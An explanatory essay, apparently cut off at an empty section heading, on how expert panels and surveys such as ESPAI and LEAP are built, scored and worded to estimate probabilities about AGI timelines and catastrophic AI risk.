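# Using a panel of leading AI researchers to estimate probabilities about advanced AI

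## What an expert panel is and what it can contribute to a forecast

In forecasting about artificial intelligence (AI), an expert panel is a group of people whom a researcher or publisher selects by stated criteria and whose forecasts they collect or compile for publication. Research institutes, newspapers and forecasting websites use such panels to make numerical forecasts of events that have never happened. They ask most often about the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that matches people across most cognitive work. A typical published estimate would be "there is a 30% chance of AGI by 2030". Readers can learn little from that estimate unless they know who gave it and what that person would count as AGI.

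An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire by dividing last year's fires by the number of houses, but there are no earlier cases of AGI to count. A 30% probability of AGI therefore expresses how strongly someone believes it will come, in the sense that would guide that person in choosing a side of a bet. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), covers expert surveys alongside prediction markets, scenario analysis and models that project from trends in computing power. These projections also depend on judgment, because a trend in computing power gives a date for AGI only after somebody has judged how much computing power AGI needs. AI researchers are an obvious group to ask for such judgments, since they know where present systems fail and what their colleagues are trying next, though this knowledge may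 not make them good at predicting when future events will happen.

### Timelines and medians

Someone who gives AGI a 30% chance by 2030 also has some probability in mind for 2035 and for 2060. Forecasters call this probability distribution over years the person's timeline. Surveys recover only a few points of it. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a 2012–13 poll about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), defined as a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents named the years by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% probability that HLMI would exist. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075.

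The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. For the 50% point, the mean was 2081, about forty years later than the median, because nobody could name a year before 2012 but the form accepted any year up to 5000. Suppose five people answer 2030, 2035, 2040, 2060 and 3000. Their median is 2040, but their mean is 2233, which is far from all five answers. A median can also include answers of "never" by counting them as later than every year. Müller and Bostrom left such answers out of their averages, which matters little at the 50% point (7 people) and more at the 90% point (28 people, or 16.5%).

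A publisher has to interpolate between these years to get "the chance of HLMI by 2030". A straight line between 10% in 2022 and 50% in 2040 gives about 28% for 2030, but no respondent stated that number, and a curve of another shape would give a different one.

A median also hides how much experts disagree and how uncertain each of them is. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked experts for their 25th, 50th and 75th percentile forecasts. The median expert expected generative AI to assist 18% of American work hours in 2030, and gave a 75% chance that the figure would be at least 9%. Across all questions that asked for these percentiles, each expert's own uncertainty accounted for 49% of the total variation and disagreement between experts for 51%. Experts disagreed very widely on some questions. For example, the quarter of experts with the highest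 forecasts thought that drugs discovered with AI would bring in most of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040, while the quarter with the lowest forecasts put the share below 10%.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is calibrated if events to which she gives 70% happen about 70% of the time. A single forecast is hardly enough to show whether she is. For example, no machine could do most human professions in 2022, but this doesn't count against the people who had given a 10% chance that one could by then, because they had put a 90% chance on that outcome.

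The usual way to score a forecast is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25 each time, so a forecaster who averages above 0.25 has done worse than that.

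Because the errors are squared, a forecaster expects the best (lowest) score when she reports the probability she believes. If she believes 70% and says so, she expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she says 90% to sound bold, she expects 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. Statisticians call a rule with this feature a proper scoring rule. However, a forecast for 2060 can't be scored until 2060, unless the event happens sooner. Sarma and colleagues therefore count the shortage of forecasts with known outcomes among the field's main weaknesses.

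### From a single poll to a standing panel

Polls of this sort predate the current wave of AI. Müller and Bostrom recount that in the early 1970s the British researcher Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists how many years away adult human-level machine intelligence was. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, 100 of 123 voters said machines would need more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, or would never do it. Two later polls, in 2009 and 2011, had 21 and 35 respondents.

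Müller and Bostrom wanted a larger sample and questions that others could repeat. They invited 549 people from four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants in two conferences on AGI and its risks, members of the Greek AI association, and the hundred most cited authors in the field. They received 170 answers. The reply rate ran from 10% in the Greek association to 65% at the AGI conferences, which Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted in Oxford. People from those conferences therefore supplied 72 of the 170 answers, and the poll's best-known number, the overall median year for a 50% chance, leans towards their views. Their median and the overall median were both 2040, while the median in each of the other three groups was 2048 or 2050.

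In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, led the first Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), a survey of researchers who had published at leading AI venues. She repeated it in 2022, 2023 and 2024. As she explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method, her team wrote to about 20,000 researchers in 2023 and 2,778 took part. ESPAI also uses the term HLMI, but defines it as something harder to achieve, unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A chart that plots the 2012–13 poll and ESPAI as one line therefore combines answers to different questions.

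The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. It recruited 339 experts from computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy organisations, and plans to question them every month for at least three years. It puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, people who were among the most accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, usually on geopolitics.

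### The forms a panel takes

ESPAI is a mass survey. Its great strength is that it collects the views of thousands of researchers who have never given an interview about AGI. Its size also lets AI Impacts give different wordings of a question to randomly chosen respondents and compare the results, which is how Grace knows that wording affects the answers. But respondents spend only about 15 minutes on the survey and receive a flat payment, $50 in 2023, however accurate their forecasts turn out to be. And since different people reply in different years, a shift in the median may mean that researchers have changed their minds or that different researchers have answered.

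A standing panel such as LEAP removes most of that last doubt, because the same people answer again. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), for instance, reports on a question first put to the panel in the summer of 2025. Panelists also work harder. Murphy and colleagues found that the median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and they collected written reasons along with the numbers. They fix the resolution criteria (the written rule that decides whether an event happened) in advance and tie payment to accuracy through a proper scoring rule. Some of their questions had answers as early as the end of 2025, so they can test whether people who forecast near events well hold different views about distant ones.

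The drawback is that the panel is small and unusual. When Murphy and colleagues first reported, 61 people sampled as computer scientists and 57 from industry had completed a survey. Experts who agree to answer surveys every month may differ from those who decline, and weighting corrects only for traits that the researchers can observe. Panelists also see how their forecasts compare with everyone else's, so their later answers are less independent than their first.

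In a tournament with debate, participants forecast, argue with one another and forecast again. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) used this format with experts and superforecasters, and the Forecasting Research Institute published an assessment of its near-term accuracy in September 2025. Debate can correct plain factual errors. It can also show, much better than a questionnaire can, whether two groups disagree because they have different information or because they weigh the same information differently. But a debate takes far more of each participant's time than a questionnaire, and a confident speaker may persuade the others without being right.

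The Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, lets panelists exchange reasons without meeting. Panelists answer anonymously, a facilitator sends them a summary of the answers and arguments, and they revise their answers over several rounds. Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer ran a well-known early example at RAND in 1964, with automation among its topics. Anonymity protects junior panelists from the influence of famous ones, but it does not remove the pressure to move toward the middle of the group. A panelist who sees that her answer is far from the others may change it because of a good argument or because standing alone is uncomfortable, and the final spread of answers looks the same in both cases. The results also depend heavily on what the facilitator puts into the summary.

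The remaining form needs no cooperation from the experts. A compiler goes through interviews, essays and testimony and lists what named people have said. Müller and Bostrom point to an early spreadsheet of AI predictions compiled this way. Murphy and colleagues do something similar on a small scale when they compare their panel with the heads of leading AI companies, who have publicly predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. Such a list includes people who would never fill in a survey, and it attaches each claim to a name, so anyone can hold the speaker to it later. Its weakness is that the speaker chose the event, the wording, the moment and whether to mention a probability. People with striking views, or with a company to finance, also speak in public more often than people who are unsure. Müller and Bostrom also cite earlier work on a suspicious pattern, that predictions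 tend to land about 25 years ahead no matter when people make them.

Some expert panels, such as those of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), produce no probabilities. AI100 grew out of a 2008–09 panel on long-term AI futures, and Stanford University accepted it as a century-long programme in 2014. Every five years, a standing committee recruits a study panel of researchers to answer the same questions afresh. Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford led the third panel, whose 127-page report came out on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026). The report answers twelve standing questions and discusses two single topics at greater length, according to Stanford HAI (2026), the university institute that administers the study.

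Unlike a number, agreed text can explain a mechanism and commit a varied group to a common description of where things stand. But agreement tends to favour sentences that everyone can sign. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, lists among the report's main points that few people foresaw five years ago where AI would be today, and that the next five years should surprise us as much if the pace holds. That may well be true, but no one could compute a Brier score for it. The report does contain percentages. Infobae picks out a Pew Research Center finding that 56% of experts, against 17% of the American public, expect AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. But the 56% is a share of people, so it would be the same if every one of those experts only just leaned that way.

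### Reporting opinion and forecasting events

Readers use a panel's figures either to learn what AI researchers believe or to estimate what will happen. A figure accurately reports belief if asking every researcher would have produced the same one. Low response rates and loosely worded questions can make it inaccurate, and a second survey can check for both problems. Even an accurate report of belief can be a bad forecast, because the researchers may be mistaken, and only events can show whether the forecast was good.

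The strongest part of Grace's case for her survey is that it reports what AI researchers think. In the 2023 ESPAI, the median respondent gave a 5% or 10% chance, depending on the wording, to human extinction or a similarly severe outcome. This contradicts the view, which Grace writes in the FAQ that people have often assumed or asserted, that nobody who works in AI worries about it as a threat to human existence. If that view were correct, the public would have good reason to relax. The survey is evidence against it even if 5% is a poor estimate of the danger.

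She also argues that a government deciding whether to speed up or regulate a technology is already relying on some view of the future. Where no trustworthy model exists, she thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unspoken guess of whoever decides. But she calls the figures "rough estimates" and would usually rather people took them as a reason to study a question further than acted on the exact values. She notes that respondents disagree so much on many questions that most of them must be fairly far from the truth, though this doesn't settle whether the group as a whole is.

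Murphy and colleagues cite a large literature, much of it on markets and elections, in which the combined forecast is more accurate than most of the individual forecasts, and a simple median does well compared with more complex formulas. They add the usual condition that the judgments be independent and unbiased. AI researchers read the same papers and work with the same systems, so they may share errors. Errors in opposite directions cancel, but the median doesn't remove an error that nearly all of them share, and a sample of 2,778 only makes the result look more precise. Pollsters can discover a shared error by checking their forecasts against election results every few years, but forecasts of AGI have had no such test.

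Sarma and colleagues, in a text that language models drafted and human researchers directed and checked, conclude that planners should use such forecasts to structure scenarios and should not optimise around a single date. That is sensible advice for someone who would otherwise build a budget on one median year. But a planner with five scenarios and limited money still needs probabilities, because she has to decide how much to spend on each scenario, which depends partly on how likely she thinks it is.

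## Choosing who sits on the panel

Anyone who bases plans on a panel's probabilities also relies on whoever chose the panelists. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an extreme case, a survey of people who attended an event at Harvard University about the danger of AI. The survey adapted a question from the 2023 ESPAI about the chance that AI causes human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. The attendees' mean answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the researchers in ESPAI. The wording differed slightly, and AI had advanced for two years between the surveys. But the audience had also chosen to attend, and people who worry about AI are more likely to do so.

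### Whom to ask

Conference authors are the easiest population to define, because anyone with a paper at a listed conference in a given year qualifies and the publisher does not judge merit. However, a doctoral student with one paper counts as much as the chief scientist of a large laboratory.

A list of the most-cited scientists leaves out beginners. But citations build up over years, so the list favours people who led the field some time ago. The list also depends on what its compiler counts as AI. For LEAP, Murphy and colleagues searched a citation database by topic, and their topics included mineral prospecting and earthquake warning as well as neural networks.

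Heads of AI laboratories know about systems that nobody outside their laboratories has seen, and they decide how much computing power to buy next. Very few people hold this job, and all of them have money at stake.

Safety researchers, who study how advanced AI could cause harm and how to prevent it, have usually thought about catastrophic risk for longer than other AI researchers. Many of them took up the subject because they already believed the risk was high, so a high average estimate among them is weak evidence that the risk is high. The same problem affects other AI researchers to some degree. Sarma and colleagues note that surveys of AI researchers may include too many optimists about what AI can achieve, since optimists are more likely to make a career of AI.

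Economists are worth including on the panel for questions about wages, growth or how fast firms adopt a technology, but they have less to add on whether a model will pass a given test.

Critics are harder to recruit as a group because they work in different professions and make different criticisms. Some think present methods will never produce AGI. Others think talk of AGI distracts from harms that AI is already doing, and they may refuse to give a probability. A publisher who sets out to find "two sceptics" is also choosing the forecasts that the panel was supposed to supply. It is safer to recruit from fields where doubt is common, such as robotics or cognitive science, and accept whatever views the recruits hold.

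The evidence is mixed on how much panellists' backgrounds affect their forecasts. Murphy and colleagues found that computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers gave much the same forecasts. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers and found academics more sceptical than laboratory staff about explosive growth. Both findings may be right, because many of LEAP's early questions were about measurable things such as electricity use and working hours, while Field and colleagues asked about AI that automates AI research, where laboratory staff may have seen things that academics have not. Twenty-five interviews are too few to show how large the difference is, but they are enough to justify reserving seats for both groups, which does little harm if the groups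 turn out to agree.

### How ESPAI and LEAP recruit

ESPAI invites every researcher it can reach from a fixed set of venues. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the fourth round, which ran in December 2024 and came out in September 2026. According to the Hungarian business site Portfolio, the team emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at one of five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the journal JMLR. It received 2,052 replies, or about 10%. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, who made up almost a quarter of the replies, leaving 1,580 for the analysis. Some of the addresses that didn't reply presumably belonged to ineligible people too, so the response rate among eligible researchers could be somewhat higher or lower than 10%.

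Portfolio also reports the survey team's caveat that the sample probably contains too few researchers from frontier companies, which build the most advanced models. These companies publish less and less at the six venues. Adding more conferences would not solve this, because any list of conferences will miss people who have stopped publishing. The choice of conferences otherwise seems to matter little. When AI Impacts went from two venues to six in 2023, researchers from the new venues held similar opinions to those from the old ones, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), the journal article on that survey.

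For LEAP, Murphy and colleagues instead wanted the experts policymakers would be most inclined to consult. They compiled separate lists for four groups and expanded them when too few people joined. They also invited the people on *TIME* magazine's 2023 and 2024 lists of the most influential people in AI.

| Group | Main sources of names | People listed | Completed a survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | Most-cited AI authors, with a separate list for younger ones; lead authors of the best-reviewed papers at NeurIPS and ICLR | 719 | 61 (8%) |
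| Economics | Highly cited authors on AI, technology and growth; a standing panel of prominent economists; people at conferences on the economics of AI | 773 | 66 (9%) |
| Industry | Core contributors to leading models; randomly chosen technical staff at AI companies that had raised at least $500 million | 1,640 | 57 (3%) |
| Policy | Randomly chosen research staff at 62 think tanks or units within them | 881 | 96 (11%) |

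The last column adds up to 280, but the panel's published total is 339, probably because it includes people recommended by other invitees. Murphy and colleagues let each invitee recommend two peers they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with, which makes it harder for a group of friends to fill the panel. A recommended person had to meet the standard of one of the other lists or have more than 1,000 academic citations (300 for students and recent graduates).

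The percentages are low even though LEAP pays experts $2,000 a year, or about $167 a survey. LEAP takes much more of their time than ESPAI does, and 23% fewer experts completed its second survey than its first. Participation is weakest among people from industry in both designs. LEAP listed more than twice as many people from industry as from computer science but ended up with fewer participants from industry.

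Other recent studies with written entry rules have had the same problem. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, looked for at least two years of professional work on AI risk and at least three substantial publications or similar works, and most participants had both. Only nine participants, 4% of those whose employer is recorded, worked at a frontier AI company. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) accepted safety and ethics researchers who had at least one published paper or a senior post, and did not pay them. More than 90% of its 93 participants were in North America or Europe. Entry rules only determine who is eligible, so organizers who need staff from frontier AI companies, or researchers in Asia, have to reserve places for them and keep sending invitations until those places are filled.

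### People who do not reply

If only 10% of the invited researchers respond to a survey, the other 90% may think differently from those who replied. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 researchers in a field are worried about catastrophe, and 20% of them reply, compared with 10% of the others. The survey then receives 60 replies from worried researchers and 70 from the rest, so 46% of respondents are worried, although the figure for the whole field is 30%.

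Inviting more people doesn't correct for worried researchers replying more often. With 20,000 invitations, they would still send 46% of the replies (1,200 of 2,600), though they make up only 30% of the field. A random sample of 1,580 people has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, but that margin covers only chance variation in who is sampled, not this 16-point error. A much higher response rate would help. If 900 of every 1,000 researchers replied, including all 300 who are worried, the worried would make up 33% of replies.

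The factor of two is realistic. Among LEAP's invitees, 14% had ties to Effective Altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has long been interested in catastrophic risks from AI. Among respondents, the share was 28%, so people with such ties responded about 2.4 times as often as people without them. The share of staff from leading laboratories fell from 18% of invitees to 8% of respondents, which means they responded about 40% as often as everyone else.

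Murphy and colleagues corrected for both differences by raking, a method from opinion polling that adjusts the weight of each reply until the respondents resemble the invitees in age, gender, region and other listed traits. The overall results hardly changed. This is reassuring for LEAP's early questions, though few of them were about catastrophe. But employees of laboratories that discourage outside forecasting may know different things from the respondents, and reweighting cannot correct for that.

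ESPAI has faced this objection most often. In a comment on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, one reader suspected that researchers who were unconcerned about AI risk had not opened the survey. AI Impacts gives several replies in its FAQ. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most recipients could not have known that the survey would ask about extinction. The team paid respondents and sent many reminders, which gave people with no special interest in the topic a reason to take part. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so the questions on extinction did not drive many people away.

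AI Impacts also looked separately at respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median probability of extinction or a similar outcome was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. This is the best of the replies, because it shows that people with a strong prior interest in the subject did not produce the median. It can't rule out every kind of bias, though. Researchers who ignore the survey because they find the subject silly have probably thought little about it too, but their answers are missing from both the subgroup and the full sample.

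There is a little direct evidence about such people. In 2024 AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link to explain why they had declined. Twelve did, and two said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research. Some of the measurable bias is in the opposite direction from the one critics suspect. In 2023, people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely than average to respond, and those who did respond expected HLMI sooner and gave higher probabilities of disaster. Grace accepts that some bias is likely to remain and suggests paying some invitees much more than $50 to see how much the answers change, which would be more informative than further argument about motives.

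She also compares ESPAI with *Visions, Values, Voices*, a 2025 survey by Cian O'Donovan and colleagues that had 53% more respondents than the 2023 ESPAI but a response rate of 4%, against ESPAI's 15%. By Grace's account, O'Donovan and colleagues chose the survey population themselves in a way that outsiders can't reconstruct, did not appear to report any effort to reduce or measure non-response bias, and apparently excluded 20% of completed surveys. Grace runs the competing survey, ESPAI, which itself dropped 23% of its replies in 2024, though for a stated reason. Her point about the population is still a good one, because readers can't work out who is missing from a survey without knowing who was eligible.

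A 4% response rate is not unusual in this population. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) reports a survey on a subject unrelated to fear of AI. Its team invited all 3,445 eligible authors from the 2026 AAAI conference, offered them about $10 each, and received 98 completed surveys, a response rate of 2.84%. ESPAI does well by comparison, but a response rate of 10% or 15% is still low enough that the error in the calculation above could easily occur.

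### Small panels and published names

With a small panel, the publisher can ask each member personally and follow up with those who don't answer. The University of Chicago's Clark Center has done this for years with a panel of prominent economists at leading American universities. In each poll, members say how strongly they agree or disagree with a few statements about economic policy, or that they are uncertain. They also rate their confidence from 1 to 10 and can add a short comment. The centre publishes every member's vote with their name. Murphy and colleagues thought highly enough of the panel to invite all 60 current and former members to LEAP.

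A reader of a Clark Center poll can see who abstained, whether the specialists differ from the rest, and what a particular member said about a similar question three years earlier. An anonymous survey of 1,580 people allows none of this. A panelist who gives AGI by 2035 a 50% chance may have weighed the evidence for years or may have no idea, and readers can use the separate confidence rating to tell which.

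The centre's answer scale would not suit forecasts of AI. An economist who agrees, with a confidence of 8, that AI will raise growth has not given an 80% probability that it will. An AI panel should therefore keep the published names, fixed membership and comments, but ask for probabilities instead of agreement.

Twelve people are also too few to measure opinion in a field. Even if the publisher chose them at random and half of them expected AGI by 2035, the margin of error would be roughly 28 percentage points. A small panel is worth having for the quality and openness of its members' judgments, and its publisher should not present their views as those of AI researchers in general.

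Publishing panel members' names can also change their answers. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI, wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces his post. This is one man's account of private conversations, and outsiders can't check it. If he is right, executives on a named panel will understate how worried they are. One remedy is to ask each member for a second, confidential answer and publish only the median of the confidential answers. If it differs clearly from the public median, readers will know that publishing names is affecting the answers.

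### Conflicts of interest

A laboratory head who predicts AGI within three years gives investors a reason to value the company more highly, so the predicted date may be too early. Self-interest could bias forecasts of catastrophe in either direction, because talk of danger makes a product sound powerful but also invites regulation and frightens customers. A publisher therefore can't correct those forecasts by simply subtracting a fixed amount.

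Critics and campaigners have interests too, though they less often hold shares. A professor who has argued for ten years that present methods will never reach AGI would be embarrassed to shorten her timeline. A campaign group that raises money by warning of extinction would find it hard to tell its donors that the risk had fallen. These interests are harder to declare than shares, and people may not notice that they have them.

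The non-profit Palisade Research has published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and these interviews show both kinds of problem. Palisade admits that it found people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more willing to take part, and that members of safety teams are overrepresented, according to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. One interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, encourages viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her. Her warning is honest, but viewers can't work out from it how far to discount what she says.

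The people who run a panel can have interests of their own. Craig Falls and Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded a good deal of work on AI risk, paid for LEAP. Grace responds to the same worry about ESPAI by saying that funding for such surveys has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money goes to respondents to reduce bias. Outsiders can't verify claims about motives, but they can check published questions and calculations, and AI Impacts offers a reanalysis of the 2023 survey with open-source code.

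Excluding everyone with a conflict of interest would remove most of the people who know about unreleased systems. Paying members for accuracy helps a little, but a fee of $2,000 will not outweigh shares worth millions. It is more practical to publish each member's interests, limit how many members share the same interest, and let members sit out some questions. Several LEAP panelists already decline questions they have inside information about.

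### A written rule for twelve seats

A publisher who wants a panel of leading figures could adopt a rule like this one:

1. A candidate must, within the past five years, have led published research on AI or its economic effects, or held a senior technical or executive post at a company that builds frontier models. She must also have given a numerical forecast in public or agree to give one to the panel.
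2. The twelve seats are divided by present employer and by research tradition, as in the table below.
3. For each seat, the publisher ranks the candidates by a measure fixed in advance, such as recent citations or seniority on a company's largest model, and invites them in that order. The publisher reports how many declined.
4. The publisher may not consider what a candidate has forecast.
5. Members declare their employers, shareholdings, grants and campaign roles, and sit out questions that their employer's unpublished plans would settle.
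6. Members serve for two years. Nobody loses a seat for an unpopular forecast.

| Employer | Seats | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that build frontier models | 4 | One seat per company; at most two chief executives or founders; at least one safety researcher |
| Universities and public research institutes | 4 | At least two whose main work is outside large language models |
| Non-profit institutes and government bodies | 2 | One who studies catastrophic risk, one who studies AI's present harms |
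| Economics departments and central banks | 2 | One who works on growth, one on employment or adoption |

The panel reserves four seats for company researchers to correct for the shortage of laboratory staff in ESPAI, LEAP and the Delphi study, but they are still a minority. The most important rule is the ban on considering candidates' forecasts. Among thirty equally qualified people, a dozen will expect AGI early and a dozen will expect it late, so a publisher who looked at their forecasts before choosing could get almost any median she wanted.

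The number of seats in each row is a judgment that no study supports. Someone else might give the companies three seats or six, and in a group this small, replacing even one member can shift the result. The rows also overlap, since a professor may advise a company or hold its shares. The rule doesn't require any researchers from China, and if the publisher added conditions for country, age and gender, there would soon be more conditions than seats. The first person invited to fill a seat will often decline, and the person who accepts may be the one who enjoys making predictions. The rule also excludes anyone who thinks no honest number can be given, a view some serious researchers hold.

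## Wording questions so that the answers can be compared and scored

A small change in a question's wording can move the answer by decades. For the 2024 ESPAI, AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same question about every occupation. According to Portfolio, the combined forecast reached 50% in 2042 for tasks and in 2098 for occupations. A newspaper could, without misquoting the survey, report either year as the date by which AI researchers expect machines to outperform people at work.

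### Every task or every occupation

The question about tasks concerns HLMI, and the question about occupations concerns full automation of labor (FAOL). In the 2023 wording given by Grace and colleagues, HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". FAOL arrives when the same is true of every occupation. AI Impacts told both groups to ignore tasks' intrinsic human advantages, such as being accepted as a juror, and to consider what is feasible, not what anyone has adopted.

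In every round, respondents have put FAOL decades later than HLMI. It should arrive at about the same time or a little earlier, because machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, and some tasks belong to no occupation. The table shows the years in which the combined forecasts reached 50%.

| Round | HLMI | FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
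| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Different people answered the two questions, so no respondent contradicted herself. The gap is also much smaller for the earliest plausible dates. The combined forecast from 2023 gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and of FAOL by 2037.

Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what causes the gap, and Portfolio reports that the 2024 team also found it unclear. If both definitions describe the same event, the gap comes entirely from the wording. But respondents may not think of an occupation as a bundle of tasks. They may imagine, for example, a machine that does each of a head nurse's tasks better than she does but still can't run a ward.

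The two questions also came with different assumptions and preliminary questions. AI Impacts told only the HLMI group to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so the FAOL group could allow for wars and depressions. Before the FAOL question, respondents were also asked when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about the job that seems hardest to automate will probably give a later year for all jobs. These preliminary questions seem likely to have caused at least part of the gap, and AI Impacts could test this by asking them before the HLMI question too.

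Some respondents may also have thought about adoption despite the instruction to ignore it. Sarma and colleagues, who are professional reviewers, describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although the definition excludes deployment. A researcher hurrying through a 15-minute survey could misread it the same way.

Grace and colleagues also estimated the date in a third way, by asking respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their area of AI had covered since they began working in it, and projecting that pace forward. The median result was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. This supports the earlier date only weakly, because machines can't do everything until the slowest area has caught up.

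Readers also can't avoid the problem by looking only at how the answers change, because between 2016 and 2022 the HLMI date moved one year earlier while the FAOL date moved 28 years later. The safest course for a publisher is to print both dates with their definitions and not average them, since the average would not answer either question.

### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes two ways of asking when an event will happen. In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents say how many years it will take for the probability of the event to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years framing, they give the probability that it will happen within 10, 20 and 40 years. Half the respondents got each version. Someone with a consistent timeline would give the same one under either framing.

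Respondents have given different dates for HLMI depending on whether the question fixed the probabilities or the years. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years (about 2040) with fixed probabilities and within 34 years (about 2057) with fixed years. The fixed-years dates were also later in 2016 and 2022. The 17-year difference in 2023 is larger than the 13 years by which the combined HLMI forecast moved between 2022 and 2023. A publisher who compared a fixed-years poll with a later fixed-probabilities poll could therefore report a large change of opinion when nobody had changed their mind. Müller and Bostrom used fixed probabilities in 2012–13, so their dates may be early partly for this reason.

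Some of the difference may come from how AI Impacts processes the answers. Suppose a respondent gives HLMI a 10% chance within 10 years, 20% within 20 and 35% within 40. AI Impacts estimates the year when she would give it a 50% chance by fitting a gamma distribution to her three answers, which gives a smooth curve that starts at zero today and rises towards 100%. That year depends on the shape of the curve beyond her last answer, whereas a respondent asked to give years for fixed probabilities names it herself.

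The numbers on the form may also influence the answers. Respondents who see "40 years" may take it as a normal timescale, while those who have to name a year for 90% can't easily say that HLMI may never come. Neither version is clearly right, so AI Impacts averages the curves from both. The resulting date of 2047 combines quite different answers from two groups.

Wording affects probabilities of catastrophe too. In the 2023 ESPAI, AI Impacts asked one group how likely AI was to cause extinction or a similar outcome, and the median answer was 5%. It asked another group how likely human inability to control AI was to cause such an outcome, and the median was 10%. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the second outcome can't be more probable than the first. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. A third group answered the first question with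 a limit of 100 years, and its median was also 5%.

The format of the answer can matter even more. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), cites a survey about human extinction by 2100 that the Institute published in 2023. The median was 5% when people answered as a percentage. It was 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they answered in the form "1 in X" and were given the odds of events such as a lightning strike as examples. A member of the LEAP team replied that this is a difficulty with measuring very low probabilities, not with framing in general. That distinction is fair, but the difficulty still applies to extinction, since many people give it a very low probability.

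### LEAP's definition of AGI

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panelists about AGI, using a much more detailed definition than ESPAI's. The system must be commercially available, which excludes models that a laboratory keeps for its own use. It must also outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The comparison is with professionals' performance in 2025, so the standard will not rise as they learn to work with AI.

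Within each occupation, the system has to win on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, so a single occupation in which it wins on only 85% would delay AGI. Running the system may cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labor. LEAP's AGI could therefore be too expensive to replace anyone, while HLMI has to be cheaper than people. But HLMI includes plumbing and surgery, which LEAP leaves out. Neither definition is stricter in every respect, and a publisher should not treat the two dates as forecasts of one event.

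Because nobody is going to test an AI system in every office occupation, the Institute asked for the chance that more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. A vote always gives a result, but respondents have to forecast their colleagues' opinions as well as the technology. Someone who expects a qualifying system in 2040 may expect the panel to argue about it until 2045. The Institute has also committed to only three years of surveys, so it is unclear who would vote in 2050.

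A footnote in the same publication describes AGI differently, as a commercial system that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Outperforming the best person in a profession is much harder than outperforming someone at the 90th percentile. The footnote is probably a loose summary, but a reader who quotes it will be applying the panel's date to a different event from the one the panel forecast.

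### What a conditional median means

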